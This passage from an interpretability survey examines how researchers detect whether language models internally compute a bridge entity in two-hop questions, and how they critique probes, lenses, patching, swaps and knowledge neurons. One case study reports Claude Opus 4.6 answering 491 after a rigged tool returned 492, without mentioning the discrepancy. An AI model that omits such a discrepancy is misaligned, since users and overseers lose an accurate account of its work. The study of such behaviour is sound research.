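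The same delay affects the answer entity, e3. In questions that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, Patchscopes first detected e3 at the last token around layer 17. Biran and colleagues also applied the output layer to what each layer's components add to the hidden state. By that measure, the MLPs favoured the predicted token in 68.5% of cases, first doing so around layer 33.

So the logit lens probably places resolution too late. Patchscopes may place it too early, because the model can finish resolving the entity during the second run. For example, a hidden state from layer 5 might contain "Imagine" and "performer" but not yet Lennon. After being inserted at layer 5 of the new prompt, it still passes through all the remaining layers, where the model could identify Lennon. A mean of 8.9 is therefore best understood as the layer by which the hidden state contains enough to produce the name. The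 original run may have needed several more layers to identify him.

### Countries and years

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) used Patchscopes to investigate why models do so much better on SOCRATES when the bridge entity is a country than when it is a year. They tested Mistral 7B v0.3 on questions for which it knew both single facts, and examined the hidden states at the end of the description and the end of the prompt. They replaced Syria with the video game StarCraft in the list of examples so that the list wouldn't encourage the model to name a country. They again sampled three continuations for each pair of layers and counted a success if any of them contained the bridge entity.

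Patchscopes found country bridges more often than year bridges, and the models also scored higher on questions with country bridges. One would expect this if the models fail on questions with year bridges because they often don't work out the year.

But the comparison covers only two kinds of bridge entity, because the others had too few usable questions, and the method may favour countries. Short descriptions of universities usually mention the country, while those of actors seldom include a birth year. The prompt also lists an actor, a company and a game, so "1984" would be an odd addition. Some of the difference could therefore arise because the model puts countries into words more easily than years.

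### Training a probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recognise the bridge entity in hidden states. They run the model on many two-hop questions, save the hidden state h at a chosen token and layer, and label each state with its question's bridge entity. Training then finds a weight vector w and an offset b for each candidate entity, so that w · h + b is highest for the correct one.

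A probe can find information that the output layer would miss. It can work in early layers, distinguish John Lennon from John Legend, and give a numerical score for each candidate. But it needs labelled examples and can only recognise entities that appear in them.

A probe's main weakness is its flexibility. A probe trained on questions about "Imagine" can learn that this title goes with the label "Lennon", even if the model itself never identified the performer. The probe would then be supplying the first hop. Researchers can check for this with a control task, in which they assign each song a random performer, such as Dolly Parton for "Imagine". They train the same kind of probe on these false labels and test it on new questions about the same songs. The model has no fact linking "Imagine" to Dolly Parton, so any success shows how well the probe can memorise titles. If a probe scored 90%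 with the real performers and 75% with the random ones, only the 15-point difference would be evidence about the model.

Another precaution is to test the probe on songs it hasn't seen, for example by training it on "Jealous Guy" and testing it on "Imagine". This requires several songs for each performer, which Yang and colleagues' LLaMA-2 prompts don't provide within a single question type, because each bridge entity occurs only once per type.

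Neither check prevents the probe from learning to detect the answer instead of the bridge entity. If all the training questions ask about spouses, every example labelled "Lennon" also has Yoko Ono as its answer. If a model takes the direct route and represents Ono but not Lennon, the probe could still output "Lennon" because it has learned to detect Ono. It would also do so on unseen Lennon songs, and the control task would miss the error because the random performers are as unrelated to Ono as to Lennon. The risk is greatest at the last token, where the model computes the answer, but it also exists at "Imagine", because the word "spouse" comes earlier in the question.

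A better control separates the bridge entity from the answer. Researchers can train the probe on questions about Lennon's birthplace and mother, then test it on questions about his wife. They can also compare bridge entities that share an answer. Lennon and McCartney were both born in Liverpool, so a probe that tells them apart in questions about birthplaces must be using something other than the answer.

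Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a probe along these lines for Anthropic's Claude models. For an unspoken intermediate such as China, they averaged the hidden states over prompts that hinted at China in different ways and asked different questions about it. They then subtracted the average over all the intermediates:

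probe for China = mean(h for China prompts) − mean(h for all prompts).

The prompts all involve China, but their wording and answers vary, so most of the information about any particular answer should average out. Because no classifier is trained, there is also less room for memorisation.

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the probe can extract the information. Biran and colleagues therefore preferred Patchscopes, which uses the model itself to read the hidden state. If the model can extract Lennon's name this way, it can more plausibly do so while answering the question.

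### Natural language autoencoders

Two new readers from Anthropic in 2026 don't need a list of candidate entities. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work together. The first, the verbalizer, takes in a single hidden state and writes a few short passages about its contents. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to recreate the hidden state. Training minimises the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction:

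loss = ‖h − reconstruction(text(h))‖².

The idea is that if the vector can be recovered from the text, the text must contain much of the vector's information. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the hidden states. This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This training kept the later explanations in ordinary language.

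One of their case studies involves an intermediate result that the model didn't write down. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. A separate analysis that traced how internal features contributed to the answer supported this.

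However, the verbalizer's main weakness is that it often invents details, which is a serious problem for a question like the running example. Given a text about Korean historical records, it might correctly identify the subject but name a source that the text doesn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. An explanation might therefore be right that the model is representing a famous English rock musician but wrong about which one, and the label for a single item depends on which musician it is.

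The verbalizer is a copy of the model under study, so it also stores the fact that Lennon performed "Imagine". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it could infer things that are not in the hidden state. If the state contains only the song and the word "performer", the verbalizer might add Lennon itself, just as the extra layers might in Patchscopes. Reading the hidden state for the same song in a prompt about its release year would be a sensible control here too.

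The choice of layer is another difficulty. The three main autoencoders each read one layer, two-thirds of the way through the model. In the open models Biran and colleagues studied, the bridge entity first became readable at the end of the description in a layer about a third of the way through the model or earlier. It may remain readable later, but an explanation from a single layer can't show when it appeared. In a separate test on a deliberately misaligned model, an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the midpoint found a concept that one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through missed.

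### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' own reader is a revised logit lens. It starts with a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in the model's final hidden state would change if each number in an earlier hidden state changed slightly. They calculated this matrix for the same token and for all later tokens in 1,000 varied prompts, then took the average for each layer. To read a hidden state h at layer l, they multiply it by the average matrix J before applying the output layer:

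lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h)).

The result is a ranked list of words that such a hidden state tends to make the model output, immediately or later in the text. If J left h unchanged, the method would be the ordinary logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last few layers, but the Jacobian lens also gives readable results at earlier layers, where the logit lens doesn't.

The tuned lens also fits a matrix for each layer, but trains it to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that on prompts with an unstated intermediate, it tends to show the answer instead of the intermediate. A probe that learns Yoko Ono in place of John Lennon has the same problem. The Jacobian lens isn't trained on the answer, but because it averages over 1,000 prompts, it can still miss how the model uses a concept in one unusual context.

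The lens shows intermediates on two-hop prompts. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. On the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reaches the top of Claude Opus 4.5's readouts first, followed by 42 and then, in the last layers, the answer, 49. This order matches the steps of the calculation, which makes the readouts more convincing evidence of intermediate results than a list of related numbers would be.

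Gurnee and colleagues also used a set of 50 two-hop prompts with known intermediates to test whether changing the intermediate changes the answer. They chose these prompts to require an unspoken inference, so we can't tell from them how often the lens would find the bridge entity on an ordinary benchmark or when the model had used a shortcut.

The basic lens has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, so it works well for single-token names such as "Spider" and "China". "John Lennon" takes more than one token, and the longer names common in many benchmarks would need one of the extensions the researchers describe. The lens's readouts are also mostly noise in the first third of the model, although Patchscopes finds many bridge entities in that part of open models. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may miss content present in those layers.

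Even in the middle layers, the lens reads only part of what the model represents. Gurnee and colleagues split their probes for unspoken intermediates into a part that the lens can express and a remainder, and the first part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance. The lens therefore misses most of the representation of China in a hidden state, though the part it can read had most of the effect on the answer.

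The model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right place, but numbers for the line length appeared in the readouts only when the researchers asked how long the line was. A concept can also appear in the readouts without affecting the task. The word "Spanish" appeared about equally often whether the model had to name the language of a Spanish passage or continue it. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states, the model named French as the language but still continued the passage in Spanish.

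## How can one tell whether the model used the bridge entity?

A model can represent John Lennon in its hidden states without using that representation to reach "Yoko Ono". The title "Imagine" may evoke Lennon whatever the question asks, while the model gets the answer from a direct association between the song and Ono.

Models also recall the bridge entity on questions they get wrong. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) examined questions that Llama 3 8B Instruct got wrong even though it knew both facts and could combine the same bridge entity and second relation in another question. Using Patchscopes, they found the bridge entity at the end of the description in 75% of these failures and 63% of correct answers. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 74% and 71%.

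To find out whether the model uses the bridge entity, researchers have to change something inside the model during a run and see how this affects the answer. Most of their tests are forms of activation patching, which replaces all or part of a hidden state with a different vector and lets the run continue.

### Nudging the recall

Yang and colleagues tested whether stronger recall of the bridge entity brings the model's answer closer to what it believes about that entity. If the model finds Ono through Lennon, then representing Lennon more strongly should make its output for the two-hop prompt more like its output for "The spouse of John Lennon is". They measured this likeness with a consistency score:

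consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂), where H(q, p) = −Σ p(t) log q(t).

Here p₂ and p₁ are the probabilities of each possible next token t after the two-hop and one-hop prompts. H(p, q) is the cross-entropy, which is small when q gives high probability to the tokens that are likely under p. Suppose the model gives "Yoko" a probability of 0.8 and "Cynthia" 0.2 after the one-hop prompt, but gives each 0.5 after the two-hop prompt. The score is −0.80, and it rises to −0.68 if the two-hop probabilities change to 0.6 and 0.4.

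The score doesn't use the correct answer, so it also works when the model is wrong about Lennon's wife. But it doesn't measure similarity alone. In the example, it would keep rising even if the model became more confident of "Yoko" on the two-hop prompt than on the one-hop prompt.

The nudge itself is a small change to the hidden state x at the end of the description. The gradient of the entity recall score gives the direction in which recall rises fastest, so the altered state is

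x(α) = x + α · ∇EntRec(x).

Yang and colleagues calculated the derivative of the consistency score with respect to α at α = 0 and kept only its sign. A positive sign means that slightly stronger recall of Lennon would make the two answers more consistent, and they counted it as evidence of the second hop. If recall did not affect the answer, about half the signs would be positive, and a model with random weights gave a rate of 0.5.

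The highest rate at any layer was 0.64 for LLaMA-2 7B, 0.65 for 13B and 0.61 for 70B. Evidence grew with model size for the first hop but not for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest this could be why larger models had not narrowed the compositionality gap. The rate was much higher than average for some kinds of question, and it exceeded 0.8 in all three models for questions about the founder of the university that a person attended.

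A positive sign on one item is weak evidence, for the same reason that a rise in recall is. A rate of 0.64 could mean that the bridge mattered on only 28% of items and the sign was positive by chance on another 36%. More than half of the positive results would then be due to chance.

Combining tests of the two hops is of limited help in telling whether the model used the bridge entity. In the 7B model, at most 46% of prompts showed both a rise in recall under entity substitution and a positive sign for the second hop. Two independent tests with the same success rates would both succeed on about that many prompts by chance (0.71 × 0.64 = 0.45). If the model composed on some prompts and took a direct route on others, both tests should succeed on the same prompts more often than that.

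The derivative also describes the effect of slightly stronger recall rather than the effect of the existing recall. If a model already relies fully on its recall of Lennon, strengthening that recall may not help, and the derivative could then be positive or negative. Yang and colleagues also changed only one layer at a time, so their rates could understate how often models compose.

### Blocking the path to the last token

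On the composed route that Biran and colleagues describe, attention has to carry information about Lennon from "Imagine" to "is". They tested this with attention knockout. At each layer, attention computes a weight for every earlier token, and they set the weight from "is" to "Imagine" to zero. They did this across seven layers at a time because the information can move gradually. If the model then no longer gave the right answer, they concluded that those layers had carried critical information.

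But that critical information need not be Lennon. A direct route also starts from "Imagine", so blocking the token would stop the model from using a stored link between the song and Ono. Knockout can show that the answer depends on what the model has computed by the end of the description, but we would expect that on either route.

The high detection rates (78% to 97% for right answers and 71% to 95% for wrong ones) combine three methods. An item counted as a detection if knockout changed the answer, if Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the last token, or if the bridge entity was the top word in what an attention or MLP component added there. Only knockout is a causal test, and the combined rates don't show how many items passed it. For wrong answers, any change in the generated text counted as a changed answer. In LLaMA 2 7B, the rate was higher for wrong answers (95%) than for right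 ones (86%), so detection is weak evidence that the model composed successfully.

### Giving the model a second pass

Biran and colleagues used back-patching to test whether models sometimes resolve the first hop too late. They recorded a hidden state at a late layer, then reran the prompt with that state inserted at the same token in an earlier layer. This gives the model more layers to finish answering the question.

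On questions that a model answered wrongly despite knowing both facts, back-patching at one of the two key tokens produced the right answer in 32% of cases for LLaMA 2 13B and 66% for Pythia 6.9B, with the other models in between. A question counted as corrected if any pair of a later and an earlier layer worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some corrections may be luck. Running the same search with hidden states from unrelated prompts would show how many.

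The same rule explains why back-patching kept 100% of the right answers. Only one pair of layers had to leave the answer intact.

A repair shows that the model could combine the facts if it had more layers. It is weak evidence about how the model answered an item it got right the first time, because the original run didn't have those layers. For example, a model that can find Ono through Lennon on a second pass may still have used a direct link on the first.

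Repairs are more useful for diagnosing failures. Yao and colleagues studied a harder group of questions, where the model knew both facts but never combined them in any context. Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the last token in only about 18% of these. Copying the hidden state from the end of the description to the last token usually repaired more of them than back-patching did. Back-patching worked better on the failures where the bridge entity had usually reached the last token. Apparently, the model fails to move the bridge entity to the last token in the first group, and moves it there but uses it too little in the second.

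### Swapping the bridge

The strongest test for a single item is the bridge swap. The tester keeps the prompt about "Imagine" but replaces the model's representation of John Lennon with that of another performer, such as Dolly Parton. The answer should change to "Carl Dean", Parton's husband, if the model uses this representation to find the spouse, but should remain "Yoko Ono" if the model has only a direct link from "Imagine" to Ono.

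This test is strong because it predicts one particular new answer. Damage to a hidden state can lead to many wrong answers, but it is unlikely to produce Carl Dean. The tester should first check that the model knows who Parton's husband was, since otherwise the swap couldn't produce his name.

Yao and colleagues made such swaps at the last token. For "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is", they replaced France with China and expected "Renminbi". These swaps succeeded in 85% of cases in Llama 3 8B Instruct and 97% in Qwen2.5 7B. They also swapped the second relation, such as replacing "official currency" with "capital", which should change the answer to Paris. This worked in only about 55% of cases.

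*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a more precise swap, which changes only two directions in the hidden state. For the question about the animal that spins webs, these are the Jacobian lens directions for "spider" and "ant". The researchers place the two directions in a matrix V, calculate how much of each the hidden state h contains (the pair of numbers c), and exchange the two amounts:

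h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c).

The rest of the hidden state stays the same. With this change at every token, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "6" instead of "8". Across 50 two-hop prompts, the answer that matched the new intermediate became the most probable in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The direction for "ant" might contain some of the direction for "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues checked for this by also swapping the answers and comparing the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swaps of the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier, as expected if the model still had to look up the number of legs.

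The result of a swap also depends on the token and layer where it is made. *MicroLens* (2026) reports swapping the state in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model, on questions about the capital of the state containing a given American city. Swapping the state at the city's name could change the answer to the new state's capital, but only until around layer 25. By then the model had already copied the state to the last token. A tester who made the same swap at a later layer would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the state.

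The same model may handle other cities differently. For questions about cities elsewhere in the world, the capital became readable from the hidden states no later than the country in 77% of items, as one would expect if the model had memorised a link between the city and the capital. Reading hidden states gives only a hint about the route, but this result is a reason not to assume that a finding about Dallas also holds for Zurich.

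### Tracing the route from Dallas to Austin

A bridge swap requires guessing where the model represents the bridge entity. An attribution graph helps find this location by mapping which internal components were active on one prompt and how strongly each influenced the others and the output.

Lindsey and colleagues built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Individual neurons usually serve several unrelated functions, so they trained a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for the MLP neurons. Many of these features respond to a single recognisable concept, such as Texas. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows Dallas features activating Texas features, while features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features both contribute to the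 answer "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

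This is about the strongest evidence one can get for a single question, but few questions are likely to yield it. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. The replacement model also copies the original's attention patterns, so it doesn't show why attention moved information from one token to another.

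Testers may not always need a replacement model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced 50 state-capital questions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using ordinary MLP neurons and tested groups of neurons by scaling their activity up or down.

### Heads that carry the bridge

Each attention layer contains many heads, which work in parallel and can each draw on different earlier tokens. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that carry the bridge entity into the final answer in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which have 5,120 heads each. They used questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, and kept only the questions for which the model could recall both facts and failed when part of the question was missing.

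They estimated how much each head mattered for three tasks: naming the bridge entity, answering the two-hop question, and answering the second hop with the bridge entity given in the prompt. After putting the three estimates on a common scale, they gave each head the score

first hop + two-hop − second hop.

A head that carries the bridge entity should matter more when the model has to work out the bridge than when the prompt names it. The researchers took the heads that scored well in all five languages, replaced each head's output with its average over other prompts, and kept only the heads whose replacement made the right answer less likely. This left 70 heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen. They also identified separate sets for individual languages, using Patchscopes as a further check.

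The selection may be less specific than the formula suggests. Ranking the heads by their importance for the two-hop question alone gives almost the same order (rank correlation 0.96), so many of them may just be useful for answering long questions.

The researchers then disabled the whole set at once on 100 correctly answered two-hop questions in each of the four languages other than English. This changed the log probability of the right answer 39 to 89 times as much as disabling the same number of random heads from the same layers. For Korean questions in Llama, the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 49% to 6%, compared with a fall to 46% when they disabled random heads.

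Part of this contrast arises because the chosen heads, unlike the random ones, were selected because two-hop answers get worse without them. A stricter comparison would use heads that matter just as much when the prompt names the bridge entity.

Doubling the output of these heads also fixed some errors. Among questions that Llama answered correctly in English but not in another language, it fixed 37% to 52%, depending on the language. For Qwen, it fixed 12% to 35%. Doubling the output of random heads fixed about 10% for Llama and 5% for Qwen. As with back-patching, these repairs show what the models can do with help.

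All these results are averages over many questions, and Kim and colleagues don't determine whether the model used the bridge entity on any single one. A large average effect could come from half the questions depending heavily on the heads and the other half not at all. Measuring the effect on each question separately would show this variation, but not what the heads had carried. In the running example, they could have carried the bridge entity, Lennon, or already the answer, Ono.

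### When the answer stays the same

If a tester removes Lennon from the hidden states and the model still answers "Yoko Ono", the model may normally rely on him but have compensated for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another attention layer increased its effect and made up for part of the damage. This behaviour, known as self-repair, is surprising because nobody disables layers in normal use.

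Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several families of models when they disabled single attention heads. The repair was usually incomplete but sometimes overshot the original effect, and its strength varied greatly from prompt to prompt. This variation is a serious problem for item labels, because the same intervention could change the answer to one composed item and leave another intact. Testers can't correct for self-repair by assuming its strength is constant.

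In the running example, after the tester removes Lennon at one layer, the prompt still contains "performer" and "Imagine", so the model may identify him again at a later layer. The tester can prevent this by holding the altered representation in place at every later layer and token.

Gurnee and colleagues used this kind of control in a follow-up with 90 prompts. When they swapped only the part of the intermediate's representation that the Jacobian lens can't express, the answer still changed in 28% of trials. When they repeated the swap but held the part the lens can express at its original value, the rate fell to 6%. Most of the first swap's effect had therefore passed through the part the lens can express, which that swap hadn't directly altered.

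An unchanged answer could also mean that the swap was too weak. In a related test on one-hop prompts, which named a country, month, animal or number, Gurnee and colleagues' swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at standard strength and 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred where the lens had found little of the original concept. Using double strength instead of standard would have changed the label in about 25 cases, so testers should choose the strength and layers beforehand on separate questions, and not search for a setting that works on each item.

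A further run can help reveal a second route, if the model has one. The tester can insert Lennon into a prompt about the spouse of the performer of "Jolene", Dolly Parton's song. If the model answers "Yoko Ono", the insertion works and the second hop can run on Lennon alone. An unchanged answer in the original prompt then suggests a direct link between "Imagine" and Ono. If the model still answers "Carl Dean", the method may have failed, or "Jolene" may have its own direct link to him, so the tester shouldn't label the item.

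### When the answer changes

An intervention can change the model's answer through general damage even when its effect looks specific. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons in a small model to zero, which reduced its preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for any answer, and Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about a particular city.

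His second experiment used two-hop questions, including one about *The Lion King* whose bridge entity is Simba and whose answer is Scar. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and gave them the values they had when the model answered the first hop. In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, the model then preferred the bridge entity to the right answer. Changing random neurons never had this effect. But using values from an unrelated two-hop question typically removed 85% to 92% of the model's preference for the right answer, so disruption accounted for much of the effect.

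Random neurons are therefore too easy a comparison. Testers should also use replacement values from other questions of the same kind and look for a particular new answer. Yavuz's models moved towards Simba, the answer to the question the new values came from, so those values may have carried the answer with them. A swap that turned Lennon into Parton and the answer into Carl Dean would be harder to explain this way, because the model would still have to perform the second hop.

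Another good control replaces the bridge entity with itself. The tester takes the representation of Lennon from a prompt about "Jealous Guy", another of his songs, and inserts it into the prompt about "Imagine". The answer should still be "Yoko Ono". If it changes, the replacement itself is disrupting the model. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) ran this check on models that pass their input through the same layers repeatedly, and the answer stayed the same in more than 98% of cases.

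It also matters where the replacement comes from. A hidden state from "The spouse of the performer of Jolene is" may already contain the answer, Carl Dean, so inserting it could produce that answer without a second hop. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) avoids this by taking each entity's representation from a neutral sentence, "This is about" followed by the name. Zhang and colleagues handled a similar problem in their small trained model by changing the second relation, so that an answer left over from earlier layers would be wrong.

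Even a swap that passes all these checks doesn't rule out a direct route. Lindsey and colleagues changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento even though they had found a shortcut running alongside the two-step route. A strong swap can outweigh the shortcut. To see how much the direct link contributes, the tester can replace the representation of Lennon with an average over many performers, keep that average in place through the later layers, and check how probable "Yoko Ono" remains. If it is still the most likely answer, the direct link was enough by itself, and a tester who had only swapped in Parton would have missed it and labelled the item "composed".

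## What happens when individual items are sorted by internal evidence?

Controlled swaps of the bridge entity take careful work on every question, so researchers who sort hundreds or thousands of questions have used simpler signals. Yang and colleagues record whether their tests of the two hops succeed on each prompt. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) measures how strongly the neurons tied to each fact respond. Khandelwal and Pavlick check how high the bridge entity ranks among the words decoded from a hidden state.

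### Success or failure on each hop

For each prompt, Yang and colleagues check whether describing the bridge entity raises its recall score, and whether raising that score brings the two-hop answer closer to the one-hop answer. A prompt can pass both tests, only the first-hop test, only the second-hop test, or neither. They count passing both as multi-hop reasoning. If each test succeeded half the time by chance, 25% of prompts would pass both.

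In LLaMA-2 7B, up to 38% of prompts passed both tests under relation substitution, and up to 46% did under entity substitution. The 46% is almost the same as the 45% expected if the two tests were independent, given their peak pass rates of 71% and 64%.

Composition should push the joint figure higher. Suppose again that each test always succeeds when the model takes that hop and is a coin flip otherwise, so that the model recalls the bridge entity on 42% of prompts and uses it on 28%. The model can only use what it has recalled, so the 28% lie within the 42%, and the share passing both tests would be

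0.28 + (0.14 × 0.5) + (0.58 × 0.25) = 0.495.

The observed 46% is closer to 45% than to 50%. However, the rates peak at different layers. The first-hop rate peaks at layer 31, the last layer, where changing the hidden state at the end of the description can no longer affect the answer. Yang and colleagues therefore set the second-hop rate at that layer to 0.5 by hand, which makes the joint rate there about 36%. The 46% must come from an earlier layer, where the first-hop rate may have been lower than 0.71.

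A small difference in the rates could change the conclusion. If the rates at that earlier layer were 0.68 and 0.62, unrelated signals would give 42%, and the pattern expected from composition would give exactly 46%. Yang and colleagues show most per-layer rates only as bars in a chart, and the numbers they print fit either explanation.

Some kinds of question did much better. Yang and colleagues count the evidence for a kind of question as relatively strong if more than 64% of its prompts pass both tests. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 kinds exceeded this threshold under entity substitution and nine did under relation substitution. Questions about the national anthem of the country with a given capital exceeded it in all three models. The threshold is 0.8 × 0.8, the share of prompts that would pass two independent tests if each had an 80% pass rate. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes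 such results as a reasoning pathway used in more than 80% of the prompts.

Yang and colleagues wanted to know how often the pathway exists, even when it isn't the main influence on the answer. They also included prompts that the model answered wrongly. Passing both tests is therefore a weaker condition than the label "composed", which requires that the model used the bridge entity to produce the answer.

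### Neurons tied to a fact

*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* sorts only correct answers, using the activity of MLP neurons. Mistral-7B has 14,336 of them in each of its 32 layers, and each produces one number, its activation, for every token. The researchers looked for the few neurons that contribute most to a particular fact and called them knowledge neurons.

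One of their questions asks who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice, a car. The bridge entity is General Motors and the answer is Mary Barra. To find the neurons for the second hop, the researchers asked the model who chairs General Motors, in at least five phrasings. For each neuron, they estimated how much it adds to the probability P of "Mary Barra" as its activation rises from zero to its normal value a:

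contribution ≈ a × (average slope of P at 20 evenly spaced activations up to a).

If a is 2 and the average slope is 0.03, the neuron contributes about 0.06, or six percentage points. The researchers kept the neurons whose contribution passed a threshold in enough of the phrasings, which left an average of 22 to 28 per fact, depending on the model. They found the first-hop neurons the same way, by asking who makes the car and measuring contributions to the probability of "General Motors".

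A fact's score is the average activation of its neurons. These scores were on average 8% to 13% lower when the models answered two-hop questions without written reasoning than when the models answered direct questions about the same facts.

The researchers then compared the scores for each correctly answered question with a threshold based on the direct questions. If both facts passed, they classed the answer as multi-hop reasoning. Otherwise, they called it a shortcut. This use of "shortcut" is broad, since it could include reciting a memorised sentence that contains the whole two-hop fact. The table gives the share of correct answers that they classed as shortcuts.

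| Model | No written reasoning | Asked to reason step by step | Also shown worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 9% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 39% | 36% | 11% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 28% | 4% | 2% |

The TFRKN dataset has 4,550 questions, but these results come from the 1,072 for which all three models knew both facts. Without written reasoning, Mistral-7B answered 687 of these correctly, LLaMA2-7B 509 and LLaMA3-8B 740. The published percentages give 304, 201 and 208 shortcuts, respectively, if they are shares of all correct answers. With that denominator, the percentages match whole numbers of questions, although a note in the table's caption could suggest that the table covers only two of the four classes.

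The paper doesn't give the threshold's value, and the shares could depend heavily on it. If a fact's neurons average 2.0 on the direct question and 1.7 on the two-hop question, the fact would count as recalled under a threshold of 80% of the direct score but not under one of 90%. Because the average drop is about 10%, a threshold near 90% would probably put many similar questions in different classes.

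The method also produces part of the fall in shortcuts with written reasoning. A model has to make the words "General Motors" likely in order to write them, and the researchers selected the first-hop neurons because they make those words likely. Written reasoning should therefore raise the first-hop score whether or not the model needed to recall General Motors to answer. The models also answer more questions correctly with written reasoning, so the columns describe different sets of answers.

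### What happened when the neurons were silenced

The researchers also silenced knowledge neurons, by setting their activations to zero, on questions that the models had answered correctly without written reasoning. The next table compares the results with the classification. All figures are shares of correct answers. The silencing figures are calculated from the reported falls in accuracy, because a few of the percentages printed in the paper don't match those falls.

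| | Mistral-7B | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as recalling both facts | 56% | 61% | 72% |
| Wrong after silencing first-hop neurons | 31% | 38% | 36% |
| Wrong after silencing second-hop neurons | 45% | 51% | 57% |
| Wrong after silencing both sets | 77% | 64% | 91% |
| Wrong after silencing random neurons | 9% | 26% | 4% |

Silencing these first-hop neurons spoiled only about a third of the answers. If the models needed them for every answer classed as multi-hop reasoning, it should have spoiled at least 56%, 61% and 72%. In LLaMA2-7B, silencing random neurons spoiled 26% of answers, so much of the 38% spoiled by silencing first-hop neurons may be due to general damage.

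The combined results also don't fit a chain with two necessary links. In such a chain, silencing either set of neurons should spoil mostly the same answers, so silencing both should add few errors. Yet in Mistral-7B, the share of wrong answers rose from 45% with only the second-hop neurons silenced to 77% with both sets silenced. Many answers must therefore have survived the loss of the second-hop neurons but not of both sets.

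One explanation is that a model can recall the same fact in several ways. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually keeps getting a fact right until researchers alter many of its neurons. Most of those neurons represent ideas connected with the fact. A model could therefore lose 25 neurons for "General Motors makes the Holden Caprice" and still identify the company through others.

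This would explain why so many answers survived, but it also weakens the classification. If a model can recall a fact without a particular set of neurons, low activity in that set doesn't show that the model failed to recall the fact. In that case, some of the 304 answers that the researchers classed as shortcuts in Mistral-7B could be composed.

### Do second-hop neurons just promote the answer?

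The researchers selected the second-hop neurons because they raise the probability of "Mary Barra". Any route that leads to Mary Barra might activate them, including a direct link from the car to her name. The second-hop score would then be weak evidence of which route the model took, and the classification would depend almost entirely on the first-hop score. This may be why, in most of the shortcuts, only the second-hop fact passed the threshold. The researchers think the models skipped the first step in these cases and used the second fact directly.

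Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that promotes the word "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. Such a neuron could easily appear among those for the performer of "Imagine", and its activity would not show that the model had recalled John Lennon.

The knowledge-neuron study includes a small test of this problem. It took the 26 neurons it had found for the fact that Paris is the capital of France and measured them in other sentences that lead to "Paris", such as one about the city where the Louvre is located. The scores were 56% to 83% as high as for "The capital of France is". The neurons therefore respond more strongly to the fact they were meant to represent, but the difference is small enough that the threshold still matters. The study doesn't give scores for sentences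 that lead to a different city, which would show how much of the remaining activity is related to Paris at all.

They did check that different facts usually have different neurons. In 6,000 random pairs of facts, the average overlap was between one and four neurons. But two random facts seldom have the same answer, so this check doesn't show how much the neurons would overlap for two facts about Mary Barra.

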